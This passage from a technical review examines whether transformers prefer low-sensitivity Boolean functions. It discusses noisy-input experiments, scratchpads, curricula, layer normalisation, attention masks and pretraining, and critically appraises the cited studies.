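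On text, the networks each had four layers and no pretraining, but they may not have fitted the data equally well. A classifier that gives nearly every pair of sentences the same answer would also have a sensitivity close to zero, so the MRPC figure of 0.002 is hard to interpret. On QQP, a GPT-2 model, which has a causal mask, was more sensitive than RoBERTa but much less sensitive than the LSTM. Like the LSTM, it was more sensitive to recent tokens.

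Vasudeva and colleagues also prove a weak bias towards low degree for infinitely wide transformers with a simplified, linear form of attention. These networks learn a product of fewer bits at least as fast as a product of more bits if both products have an even number of bits or both have an odd number. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the comparison that matters in the product task, between a single bit and a product of two. Vasudeva and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem also can't explain why transformers are less sensitive than feedforward networks, because feedforward networks have the same property.

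### Robustness and flat minima

Less sensitive networks should cope better with corrupted inputs, and this can be proved for Boolean functions. Suppose each bit of a random input keeps its value with probability ρ and otherwise takes a random value. Vasudeva and colleagues prove that the output changes with probability at most ½(1 − ρ^M), where M is the square of the maximum sensitivity. The Fourier expansion gives a tighter bound, ½(1 − ρ^as(f)), where as(f) is the average sensitivity, because ρ^k is convex in k. For majority on 101 bits with ρ = 0.99, the first bound is practically 50% and the second is about 4%.

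For images, the evidence from comparing architectures is correlational, because the architectures differ in many ways besides sensitivity. On CIFAR-10-C, a set of test photographs with 14 kinds of corruption such as blur, noise and fog, the two vision transformers were more accurate than the two convolutional networks on almost every kind.

Vasudeva and colleagues therefore also changed the transformer's sensitivity while keeping its architecture fixed. They either added noisy copies of the training images with their original labels or penalised the transformer for changing its output when they added noise to a random patch. The noisy copies reduced sensitivity from 0.0050 to 0.0007, and the penalty reduced it to 0.0026. Accuracy on corrupted images improved in both cases, especially for noise and blur. This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but training on noise also directly prepares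 a network for noisy images, so lower sensitivity may not be the only cause. Noise can also change which rule is best to learn. Peters and colleagues show that in Boolean tasks, the best rule for noisy inputs often has lower sensitivity than the function that produced the labels.

The penalty also led to flatter minima. The connection between input sensitivity and flatness is exact for a linear model. Its output is the dot product of the parameters and the input, so any change in output caused by perturbing a nonzero input could also come from perturbing the parameters. To test this in a vision transformer, Vasudeva and colleagues added small random noise to the trained parameters. With the penalty, the average change in output fell from 39.2 to 9.0, and the share of predictions that changed fell from 53% to 40%. The drop in average change may exaggerate the effect, since a network can reduce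 that average just by producing smaller outputs.

Lowering sensitivity in this intervention also flattened the solution. Hahn and Rofin prove a related result, that transformers computing highly sensitive functions of long strings must sit in steep minima. To show that training favours low sensitivity because it favours flat minima, one would need to make solutions flatter and measure the effect on sensitivity.

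### Sensitivity during delayed generalisation

The link between sensitivity and delayed generalisation, or grokking, is purely correlational. Vasudeva and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add two numbers modulo 113. The model fitted the training data by about epoch 500, but its test accuracy stayed low until about epoch 9,800. Sensitivity fell at first, rose until epoch 3,000, and then declined steadily while test accuracy stayed flat. They interpret the decline as hidden progress towards the general solution. The size of the weights, another candidate measure of progress, barely changed over the same period.

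On PARITY(40,4), by contrast, sensitivity rose while accuracy was still near 50%, then settled at 0.1, the target's normalised sensitivity, when the transformer learned the function. Progress can therefore show up as a rise in sensitivity on one task and a fall on another, so anyone using sensitivity to monitor training would need to know roughly how sensitive the final rule should be.

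## Noisy inputs: a simpler rule that fits almost as well

Two rules can also fit the training data closely when it contains feature noise, meaning random flips of the input bits. The labels come from the clean strings, but the network sees only the noisy ones, so the function that made the labels, the target, may not be the one that predicts them best. Peters and colleagues trained transformers on noisy strings and tested them on clean ones. They argue that the best rule for noisy strings is usually less sensitive than the target, and that transformers often learn this rule instead. The difference in fit between the two rules can be very small, though it is not zero, as it is when an experimenter withholds the inputs on which two rules differ.

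### How noise creates a rival

Suppose each input bit of a five-bit AND flips with a probability of 20%. When the network receives five 1s, the chance that all five were 1 before the noise is 0.8⁵, or 33%. The chance is even lower for every other string, so the best prediction is always "false". This constant rule has a sensitivity of zero, compared with an average sensitivity of 0.3125 for AND.

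The general recipe is to take every clean string that could have produced the observed string z, weight each by its probability, and average the target's labels. The noise-optimal rule returns the sign of that average. In terms of the Fourier expansion, with flip rate p, it is

f*(z) = sign( Σ_S (1 − 2p)^|S| · f̂(S) · z_S ).

Flipping each input bit with probability p multiplies a term's coefficient by 1 − 2p for every bit in the term. At a flip rate of 20%, a single bit keeps 60% of its coefficient, a product of four bits keeps 13% and a product of eight keeps less than 2%. Input noise therefore has the largest effect on the terms that contribute most to sensitivity. Label noise shrinks all terms equally and leaves the target as the best predictor. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers still learn sparse parities under label noise.

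Sometimes there is no rival, because the noise-optimal rule is the target itself. This happens whenever the chance that no relevant bit has flipped is above one half, since the observed string's own label then gets more than half of the weighted vote. By this calculation, the two rules must be the same at flip rates up to 12.9% with five relevant bits and up to 8.3% with eight. Weinberger and Shayevitz (2018) note in *Self-Predicting Boolean Functions* that even when the rules differ, applying the target to noisy strings produces at most twice as many errors as the noise-optimal rule does.

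Noisy data can still identify the target. *Learning Juntas in the Presence of Noise* (Arpe, 2005) gives an algorithm that learns large classes of sparse functions exactly from strings with independent bit flips. It estimates the Fourier coefficients and corrects for the shrinkage caused by the noise. So when transformers fail to find the target, the data may well contain enough information to identify it. But ordinary training minimises error on the noisy strings, and a different function has lower error on them than the target does.

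### How much less sensitive the rival is

For a target picked at random from all Boolean functions of n bits, Peters and colleagues prove that the noise-optimal rule has an average sensitivity of about

(n/π) · arccos( 2p(1 − p) / (p² + (1 − p)²) )

when n is large. The proof compares the weighted average at one string with the weighted average at a neighbouring string. Both are sums of the same random labels with different weights, so for large n they behave like two correlated normal variables. The fraction in the formula is their correlation, and the arccosine divided by π is the probability that they have opposite signs. More noise makes the two averages more alike, so flipping a bit changes the answer less often.

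The formula gives the following values.

| Flip rate | Sensitivity of the noise-optimal rule, divided by n |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 10% | 0.43 |
| 20% | 0.34 |
| 30% | 0.24 |
| 40% | 0.13 |

At a flip rate of 20%, a random target thus has an average sensitivity of about 0.5n and its rival about 0.34n.

This holds on average, but some functions are exceptions. Peters and colleagues found none among the functions of up to four bits, or among several million random functions of five to eight bits. But they give one on six bits, a weighted vote in which one bit has more than twice the weight of any other. Its average sensitivity works out to 1.3125, while its noise-optimal rule at a flip rate of 40% has a higher average sensitivity of 1.375.

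The result also assumes that bits flip independently. If two bits always flip together, their product stays reliable even though each bit alone is unreliable, so the best predictor may depend on the product and be more sensitive than the target. Correlated flips can also make learning impossible. In an example from Arpe, exactly one of two bits flips with probability 1/2. The parity of the two observed bits is then random regardless of the true parity, so parity and its negation produce identical data.

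### Parities and majorities, where the rules coincide

Noise creates no rival rule for two of the standard test functions, parity and majority. Weinberger and Shayevitz prove that every parity, and every majority of an odd number of bits, is its own best predictor at every flip rate below one half. Parity has a single Fourier term, which noise shrinks without changing its sign. For majority, averaging over the noise preserves three properties that only majority has together: more votes for a side never hurt it, all voters count equally, and reversing every vote reverses the result. Very few functions are their own best predictors. When more than one bit flips per string on average, their share of all functions shrinks doubly exponentially with the number of bits.

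Peters and colleagues trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each flip rate on the majority of five bits out of 20, five out of 40 and three out of 50. At modest flip rates, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the maximum accuracy that the noise allows. At a flip rate of 20%, that maximum is only 73% for a network that has perfectly learned the majority of five bits and must predict labels from noisy strings, and 56% for one that has perfectly learned a four-bit parity.

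On PARITY(20,4), where many runs fail even without noise, Peters and colleagues counted a run as successful if it scored at least 95% on clean strings. Transformers and LSTMs succeeded about equally often on clean data, but with noise, transformers learned the parity while LSTMs were "practically incapable" of it.

These runs show that transformers tolerate feature noise better than LSTMs do. They provide little evidence about which of two rules a transformer learns, because the target is also the rule that fits the noisy data best.

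### 3,200 random sparse functions

To find out what happens when the target and the noise-optimal rule differ, Peters and colleagues generated 3,200 random functions of five to seven relevant bits on ten-bit strings. They trained a transformer on 5,000 noisy examples of each, at flip rates from 0 to 30%. At flip rates below about 10%, the two rules were usually the same. The target was never less sensitive than the noise-optimal rule.

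On new noisy strings, the transformers' accuracy was close to the best possible, with little overfitting. On clean strings, they recovered the target only when its sensitivity and its error on noisy data were both close to those of the noise-optimal rule, and they did worse as the gap in sensitivity grew. Lack of capacity probably didn't cause this, since Peters and colleagues had chosen model sizes and training settings that let at least 70% of runs learn such functions from clean data.

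However, as they acknowledge, the gap in fit grows with the gap in sensitivity. The more the rival outperforms the target on noisy strings, the more strongly the training loss favours it. A learner that simply found the rule with the fewest errors on noisy strings, with no preference for low sensitivity, would show the same pattern and achieve near-optimal accuracy on noisy data. The experiment also included no LSTMs, so it doesn't show whether the pattern is specific to transformers.

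### A trap with almost equal fit

Peters and colleagues therefore looked for a target whose rival is less sensitive but fits the noisy data only slightly better. They searched functions that depend only on how many relevant bits equal 1, trying four to eight relevant bits and several flip rates. They chose a function that outputs 1 when exactly three or four of its eight relevant bits equal 1. They placed those eight bits in 14-bit strings and set the flip rate to 20%.

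The noise-optimal rule follows from the definitions. The table gives the calculated probability that the label is 1 for each number of relevant bits set to 1 in the noisy string.

| Relevant bits on, after noise | Share of strings | Chance that the label is 1 | Target | Noise-optimal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 3.5% | 32% | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 10.9% | 52% | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 21.9% | 64% | 1 | 1 |
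| 4 | 27.3% | 59% | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 21.9% | 42% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 to 8 | 14.5% | 21% | 0 | 0 |

The rival differs from the target only on strings with two relevant bits on, where the two labels are almost equally likely. The target predicts 62.0% of the labels from noisy strings and the rival 62.4%, again by arithmetic. The target's average sensitivity is 3.5 and the rival's is 2.625. Peters and colleagues describe the rival's sensitivity as much lower than the target's, although it is only a quarter lower.

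Both rules have degree 8. If the weight on the eight-bit term breaks the tie, as in the definition of the minimum-degree interpolator, the target is simpler, because that term carries 1% of the target's squared weight and 11% of the rival's. But the rival is simpler when measured by average sensitivity.

One could easily tell from the noisy data which function made the labels. If the rival had made them, 82% of the noisy strings with two relevant bits on would be labeled 1, instead of 52%. But a network that outputs a class only has to pick the more common label, which is 1 for these strings under either function.

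### Where the runs ended

Peters and colleagues trained 19 transformers and 19 LSTMs on 10,000 noisy examples. On noisy validation strings, all the models scored between roughly 50% and 60%, so accuracy on noisy data is weak evidence of which rule a model had learned. Peters and colleagues also plotted each model's sensitivity and its accuracy on clean strings.

Most of the transformers moved towards the noise-optimal rule, and none learned the target, but some runs came much closer to it than others. Peters and colleagues attribute this variation between runs to randomness in training combined with the preference for simple functions. A simpler explanation is that a network trained on these labels should predict a probability of about 52% for strings with two relevant bits on. A small error in that probability is enough to put those strings in the other class, which turns the noise-optimal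 rule into the target.

The LSTMs failed in a different way. They largely memorised the training examples and did worse than the transformers on clean strings. This makes them a poor control for the effect of sensitivity, because a useful control would generalise from noisy data but have no preference for less sensitive rules.

Two details of the method affect how strongly the result supports such a preference. First, Peters and colleagues report each model at the point in training where its accuracy on noisy validation strings was highest, which slightly favours the rival over the target regardless of what the network tends to learn. Second, they use a lookup table built from 20,000 validation examples, about 78 for each pattern of the relevant bits, to represent the best possible rule. With so few examples and odds of 52 to 48, such a table would give the wrong class on more than a third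 of the patterns with two bits on, so approaching its performance is not quite the same as learning the exact noise-optimal rule.

### An added term that rewards sensitivity

Peters and colleagues then changed the training loss by adding a term based on the sensitivity of the network's current function. With this term, most of the transformers ended much closer to the target and some learned it, but only when the term's strength was within a narrow range.

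The paper gives conflicting descriptions of the loss term. The introduction and the abstract, including the version Peters and colleagues published at ICLR 2026, describe it as penalising high-sensitivity solutions. The section on the experiment describes it as penalising low-sensitivity solutions and gives it as −λI, where I is the average sensitivity and λ is the strength. Because training minimises the loss, the minus sign means that the term rewards sensitivity.

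Only the second reading fits the mechanism, because the target is more sensitive than the rival, and penalising high sensitivity would push the network further towards the rival. Peters and colleagues also introduce the term to replace the preference for simple functions with one for complex functions. They compare it to the method in *A scalable Walsh-Hadamard regularizer to overcome the low-degree spectral bias* (Gorji, Amrollahi and Krause, 2023), which is also meant to counteract a preference for simple functions. The abstract's wording would better describe the penalty that Vasudeva and colleagues used to make image classifiers less sensitive and more robust.

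It makes sense that only a narrow range of reward strengths works, because a reward that is too weak doesn't make up for the target's slightly worse fit, and one that is too strong favours functions more sensitive than the target, up to the parity of all 14 bits.

Even at the right strength, the modified loss does not favor the target over every other rule. One alternative agrees with the target except on strings with two relevant bits on, where it returns the parity of the six irrelevant bits. Its accuracy on noisy strings is 62.2% and its average sensitivity is 3.72 (arithmetic), so it does better than the target on both measures. If transformers reach the target instead, something other than the modified loss must keep them from this rule, most likely the difficulty of learning a six-bit parity from almost random labels.

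### Majority of four bits

The added term did not help on MAJ(30,4), the majority of four bits out of 30. Four bits can tie, and Peters and colleagues count a tie as 1, so the function outputs 1 when at least two of the four bits are on. Applying this function to the noisy inputs no longer gives the best prediction of the true output. At the 32% flip rate used in this experiment, the noise-optimal rule outputs 1 unless all four bits are off. The table compares this task with the trap, using sensitivity and accuracy figures that are calculated rather than measured.

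| | Trap function | MAJ(30,4) |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate | 20% | 32% |
| Sensitivity, target / rival | 3.5 / 2.625 | 1.5 / 0.5 |
| Best accuracy on noisy strings, target / rival | 62.0% / 62.4% | 68.0% / 70.2% |
| Rival's accuracy on clean strings | 89.1% | 75% |
| Transformers with the added term | reached the target at some strengths | did not come close |

For MAJ(30,4), even always answering 1 predicts the noisy data with 68.8% accuracy, which is better than the target does. Transformers and LSTMs both moved towards the best accuracy on noisy strings, with no clear difference in sensitivity. Transformers' large advantage on odd majorities almost disappeared, and no model of either kind came close to the target.

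The comparison suggests that fit matters more than sensitivity once the difference in fit is more than slight. The added term rewards the target's extra sensitivity, which is a little larger for MAJ(30,4) than for the trap function. But learning the target loses more than five times as much accuracy for MAJ(30,4), and the transformers did not learn it.

### Loss and sensitivity favour the same rule

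In all of these experiments, the less sensitive rule fits the noisy data at least as well as the target does. The noise-optimal rule, by definition, has the lowest possible expected error on noisy strings. Ordinary loss minimisation and a preference for low sensitivity therefore both favour the less sensitive rule, and the results are consistent with either explanation.

The trap comes closest to separating the two explanations, because its difference in fit is only 0.4 percentage points. Peters and colleagues also selected a data set on which the best lookup table did little better than the target, which may have narrowed the difference further. With such a small difference in loss, a preference for low sensitivity could plausibly decide the outcome. But the loss itself could also decide it, since nothing in the experiment works against it.

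Adding the term changes which rule the network learns, but this does not show why the network learned the other rule without it. When two rules fit almost equally well, a large enough reward for sensitivity will favour the more sensitive one, even in a network that had no preference to begin with.

A small change to the experiment would test the two explanations against each other by using a training set in which the label 0 outnumbers the label 1 among noisy strings with two relevant bits on. A training set of 10,000 examples contains about 1,090 such strings, and the 1s outnumber the 0s by only about 39 on average, so by chance the 0s should outnumber the 1s in roughly one training set in eight (arithmetic). On such a set, the target fits better than the rival, but the rival is still less sensitive. If a transformer learned the rival anyway, training loss could not explain the preference.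 Training would have to stop at a point that favours neither rule, for example after a fixed number of steps.

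## What changes the preference: intermediate steps, architecture and pretraining

What a transformer learns depends on whether it sees intermediate results, the order in which training examples arrive, and how its layers work. None of these changes a function's average sensitivity, so sensitivity alone cannot decide what the transformer learns. Some of their effects have little to do with sensitivity.

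### Parity one step at a time

With a scratchpad, a model writes intermediate results before its final answer. For parity, these can be running parities: the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on. Each follows from the previous one by

tᵢ = xᵢ ⊕ tᵢ₋₁,

where ⊕ returns 1 if its two bits differ and 0 if they match. For the string 1011, the steps are as follows.

| Step | Calculation | Result | Bits whose flip changes the result |
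|---|---|---|---|
| t₁ | copy x₁ | 1 | x₁ |
| t₂ | 0 ⊕ 1 | 1 | x₂, t₁ |
| t₃ | 1 ⊕ 1 | 0 | x₃, t₂ |
| t₄ | 1 ⊕ 0 | 1 | x₄, t₃ |

Computing the answer directly from the four bits has sensitivity 4, but each step in the table has sensitivity at most 2. For a 100-bit string, the direct computation has sensitivity 100, while each step still has at most 2.

Hahn and Rofin prove a general version of this. If a finite-state machine writes down its state after every symbol, the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed bound, however long the input is. Parity is the case with two states.

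They also measured how a scratchpad affects sharpness. For transformers that computed parity directly, sharpness rose steadily as the strings grew from 4 to 30 bits. With a scratchpad, it stayed low and rose little, even at lengths of about 300. The scratchpad model had an encoder and a decoder, while the other models had only an encoder, so the comparison is not perfectly matched. Even so, the result fits their theory, which predicts sharp minima only for highly sensitive functions.

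A scratchpad also creates competing rules. The written results are always correct in training, so t₃ ⊕ x₄ gives the same answer as x₁ ⊕ x₂ ⊕ x₃ ⊕ x₄ on every training example. Eight different parities of the seven available bits fit the last step equally well, and t₃ ⊕ x₄ is the only one that uses just two bits. A transformer that prefers either low sensitivity or low degree should learn it. An experimenter could check by writing a wrong value for t₃ and seeing whether the answer changes.

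### Why intermediate results help training

A scratchpad keeps sensitivity low at each step, but it also gives the network a training signal for each step. That signal could explain the benefit in any architecture.

Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, study the parity of k hidden bits out of d. They first extend earlier hardness results for gradient training to finite training sets. If training uses only the final label and an adversary may add tiny errors to the gradients, a gradient method cannot learn a randomly chosen parity of many bits within a certain polynomial number of steps.

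They then break the parity into a tree of two-bit products. A parity of eight bits, for example, becomes four products of pairs, then two products of those results, then the answer. Their one-layer transformer only has to learn which two earlier values to attend to at each step. A fixed function converts the average of the two values into their product. If the average is +1 or −1, the values match and the product is +1; if it is 0, they differ and the product is −1.

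This model can learn any such parity in a single gradient update if the loss covers every intermediate product and training supplies the correct earlier values (teacher forcing). The set-up suggests why one update is enough. When attention is spread evenly, the layer averages all the values so far, and the fixed function depends mainly on the square of that average. The square contains the product of every pair of values, including the pair whose product is the current label, so the gradient picks out the right two positions. A final label that is the product of eight bits is uncorrelated with every pair, so the square provides no signal.

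Without teacher forcing, an early mistake can cause errors in later steps. Kim and Suzuki prove that the model can still learn parity in a logarithmic number of steps if extra data let it detect and discard uninformative intermediate results.

*From Sparse Dependence to Sparse Attention* (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about the amount of data rather than the number of steps. Transformers trained on intermediate results need exponentially fewer examples to learn parity than those trained without them. The analysis covers only parity and assumes that each new token depends on exactly one token in the context.

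These proofs do not show that sensitivity is the cause. Each step in the tree is a two-bit parity, which lowers the degree and the size of the smallest correlated group as well as the sensitivity, so the proofs cannot separate their effects. The intermediate labels reveal which bits are relevant, and finding those bits is most of the difficulty of a sparse parity. Intermediate results also make parity learnable for recurrent networks, according to a 2023 finding that Kim and Suzuki's proof extends.

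### A scratchpad that does not help

Intermediate results help only if they break up the hard part of the task. Frydenlund (2025), in *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, tests this on a search problem. Several chains of nodes, or arms, lead out from a central node. The transformer receives all the connections in shuffled order, along with the node at the end of one arm, and must write out that arm from the centre. The first node after the centre is hard to find because the model must trace the arm back from its end. It can find each later node by looking up a single connection.

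Teacher forcing makes this task harder to learn, although it makes parity easier. Because training supplies the correct earlier nodes, the model can predict every node except the first with the lookup, so only the first node trains it to search. The effects differ because each running parity is a step toward the final answer, while in this task the hard step comes first and the easy steps after it don't help with it.

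Earlier work had suggested that the task is hard because the answer is so sensitive to one token, the end node. Parity can also be written as a task of this kind. Frydenlund tested the idea by including several nodes of the correct arm in the question, which should make the answer less sensitive to any one of them. This made the task learnable on small graphs. Giving a single random node from the arm worked even better, although the answer still depends on one token. A random node is often closer to the centre, so the model trains on shorter versions of the same search.

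Frydenlund concludes that there is "little empirical support" for the sensitivity explanation but does not rule it out, because the extra nodes may also have added noise. The study's scratchpad results also give the explanation little support. With some scratchpads, the model had to list the first and last node of every arm in sorted order before answering, and only 4 of 80 runs succeeded. The models learned to identify and sort the nodes but not to match the two ends of an arm. Matching them requires following the whole arm, so this step was as hard as the original task.

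### Changing the order of the examples

Controlling which strings the network sees first can also make parity easier to learn, without intermediate labels. In Abbe and colleagues' "degree curriculum", the network trains on strings with very few −1s until the loss is low, then strings with more −1s are added in stages until the network is training on the whole training set.

The first stage shows why this might work. If a string of 30 bits contains at most one −1, its parity equals

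x₀ + x₁ + … + x₂₉ − 29.

The network can begin with this linear rule, in which every bit contributes separately. As strings with more −1s enter training, the rule stops fitting and the network has to add products of two bits, then of three, and so on, rather than find a product of 30 bits all at once.

Abbe and colleagues tested the method on feedforward networks, not transformers. On the parity of 30 bits, ordinary training failed even with 100,000 examples, but the same network learned the function with the curriculum, which allowed one more −1 in the strings at each stage. On 16 bits, a four-stage curriculum reduced the number of examples needed. When the training strings are random, the early stages have few examples, since on average only about 16 of 100,000 random 30-bit strings have five or fewer −1s. Abbe and colleagues expect better results if the experimenter generates such strings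 deliberately.

Sensitivity does not explain this success, because the linear rule in the first stage has a real-valued sensitivity of 30, the same as the parity it stands in for. The two rules differ in degree, which is 1 for the linear rule and 30 for the parity, and each bit alone correlates with the label only under the linear rule.

### Activation functions and layer normalisation

The activation function also affects which rule a network learns. When x₀ was always +1, the random features model that Abbe and colleagues trained gave x₃x₄x₅ and x₀x₃x₄x₅ equal weight with ReLU, but gave more weight to x₃x₄x₅ with the polynomial activation (1 + z)⁶.

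Random ReLU units correlate unusually weakly with products of three, five or any larger odd number of bits. This makes a product of three bits no easier for the model to express than a product of four, so the smaller product loses its usual advantage. With the activation z², single bits lose their advantage over pairs. The two rules and their sensitivities are the same in every case.

In *Neural Redshift* (2024), Damien Teney and colleagues studied untrained networks and concluded more broadly that a bias towards simple functions depends on components such as ReLU activations, residual connections and layer normalisation, and that networks built from other components can favour more complex functions. Their evidence bears on the volume claim but doesn't show which of two rules a trained transformer would adopt.

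Hahn and Rofin show that layer normalisation can help transformers compute sensitive functions. Flipping one bit of a long string only slightly changes an average over the string. Layer normalisation divides each vector by its standard deviation, which magnifies this change if the standard deviation is close to zero. A transformer can therefore compute parity on long strings only if it has large parameters or magnifies strongly, and they prove that some combination of the two must grow with the length of the string. Their bound requires no such growth for majority or the copied bit.

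The trained networks showed this trade-off. Magnification was larger when the parameters were smaller, and computing parity on longer strings required larger parameters or more magnification. Transformers can sometimes learn full parity, and Hahn and Rofin followed 39 successful runs on strings of 25 bits. The loss dropped suddenly, and at the same moment sharpness rose and magnification made a small but abrupt rise. Weight decay (a penalty on large weights) then shrank the parameters, and magnification grew exponentially to compensate.

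The penalty on sensitivity therefore depends on string length and on how layer normalisation works. Implementations usually add a small constant before dividing, which limits how much the layer can magnify its input. For most inputs, a larger constant lowers the maximum sensitivity that a network with parameters of a given size can reach.

### Choosing which positions interact

Ma and colleagues changed the attention mechanism and repeated the withheld-domain tasks. They added a learnable number to the attention score for each pair of positions. Before training, they set these numbers to allow some pairs and suppress the rest. In the product task, for example, only the first two positions could interact. At the main setting, suppression multiplied a pair's attention by about two billionths before the weights were rescaled to sum to one (arithmetic). Each network had four layers, and they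 ran each task five times.

| Task | Withheld strings, standard transformer | Withheld strings, with the mask |
|---|---|---|
| Product of two bits | 0% correct | 100% correct |
| Cyclic | 4% correct | 99% correct |
| Majority of three bits | 60% correct | 100% correct |
| Three pairs | squared error 14.98 | squared error 5.44 |

On the first three tasks, the masked transformers learned the function that made the labels, which has a higher degree than the minimum-degree interpolator. Their squared error over all strings was about 0.01, so the real-valued outputs were right as well as the signs. On the three pairs, the change was partial. The exact minimum-degree interpolator would have an error of 19.25 on the withheld strings. A rule roughly halfway between the interpolator and the target would have an error of 5.44, if all three pairs shifted equally (arithmetic).

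Masks that started at random values or at zero had no consistent benefit, so the extra parameters alone did not cause the improvement. A mask that encoded the right pattern and stayed fixed during training worked nearly as well as the learnable one. It reached 80% accuracy on the product task and almost perfect accuracy on the cyclic and majority tasks.

The pattern's location in the network also mattered. Ma and colleagues produced almost the same initial attention through the query and key weights, which normally determine the attention scores. Those transformers still scored 0% on the product task because training soon erased the pattern, whereas the mask stayed close to its starting values. Weaker masks often failed too. On the product task, a mask that cut the suppressed pairs to about 0.7% of their normal attention left accuracy at 0%.

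A higher-degree rule is not necessarily more sensitive than a lower-degree one. By the real-valued measure, only the three-pairs target is more sensitive than its minimum-degree interpolator, and the mask worked least well on that task. This fits a residual preference for low sensitivity, but four tasks are too few to establish one. The three-pairs task also needs several interactions at once, and that alone may make it harder. And in the product task, the masked transformers did not learn AND, the least sensitive rule that fits.

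Designing the mask requires knowing at least part of the answer in advance, namely which positions should interact. Ma and colleagues call this an "oracle assumption". For majority, they chose the mask to block the interactions that the minimum-degree interpolator needs. The product task is less circular. Both rules depend on the same two bits, so identifying those bits does not reveal which rule to use. Hiding the irrelevant bits is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since Abbe and colleagues' transformers preferred the linear rule even on short strings. Ma and colleagues' gradient analysis explains why the mask survives training but not why it leads to the product instead of AND.

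### Pretrained language models

All of these transformers learned their task from scratch. A pretrained language model may favour a rule because it has already encountered that rule in its pretraining text. Frydenlund avoided pretrained models partly for this reason.

Some of the difficulty with parity remains after pretraining. In work from 2022 that Abbe and colleagues discuss, Anil and colleagues fine-tuned large language models on parity. The models had trouble when the test strings were longer than the training strings, and also when they were the same length but contained more of the bits that reverse the parity. However, Anil and colleagues treated parity as the only target and did not compare the sensitivities of the rules that fitted their training data.

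Other experiments put the examples in the prompt without changing the model's parameters. In 2023, Bhattamishra and other colleagues trained transformers to learn Boolean functions this way. The transformers nearly matched the best possible learning methods on simple classes of functions but did much worse on complex ones, such as parities. Large language models that had never trained on these tasks did about as well as a method that copies the label of the most similar example. Each prompt had one intended function, so these experiments test how hard the functions are to learn.

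In the same year, Chenglei Si and colleagues tested competing rules by giving GPT-3 models prompts in which two features of a text predicted the label equally well, then asking about texts where the features disagreed. The models tended to use sentiment over a superficial feature such as punctuation. It is not obvious which rule is less sensitive, because replacing one word can reverse the sentiment of a short review, while the punctuation rule depends on only a few tokens. Pretraining could also explain the preference more simply, because people label text by sentiment far more often than by punctuation.

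There appears to be no published test that measures the sensitivities of two rules that fit the same prompt and checks which one a current large model follows. The two-bit product task would be a natural starting point, with arbitrary symbols replacing the bits so that the model is less likely to recognise a familiar function. The experimenter would need to test the model both with an immediate answer and with written reasoning. A model that reasons in writing can compute a parity in steps of low sensitivity, or state both rules and choose between them, so the sensitivity of the whole rule might predict the immediate answer but not the one given after reasoning.

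### What a prediction needs besides the function

The interventions differ in what they require of anyone who predicts a transformer's behaviour from sensitivity.

| What changes | What the prediction also has to take into account |
|---|---|
| Scratchpad | the sensitivity of each step, given the results already written |
| Order of examples | which rules fit at each stage, and which bits then correlate with the label |
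| Activation function | how strongly the hidden units respond to products of each size |
| Layer normalisation | the length of the string and how much the network can magnify small differences |
| Attention mask | which positions can interact, and whether training preserves that pattern |
| Pretraining | which rules the model already knows |

Sensitivity can still be used to predict which rule a transformer with a scratchpad will learn, as long as it is calculated for each step. Predictions for the other rows require facts about the network or its training, and two transformers that differ in those facts can learn different rules from the same data.
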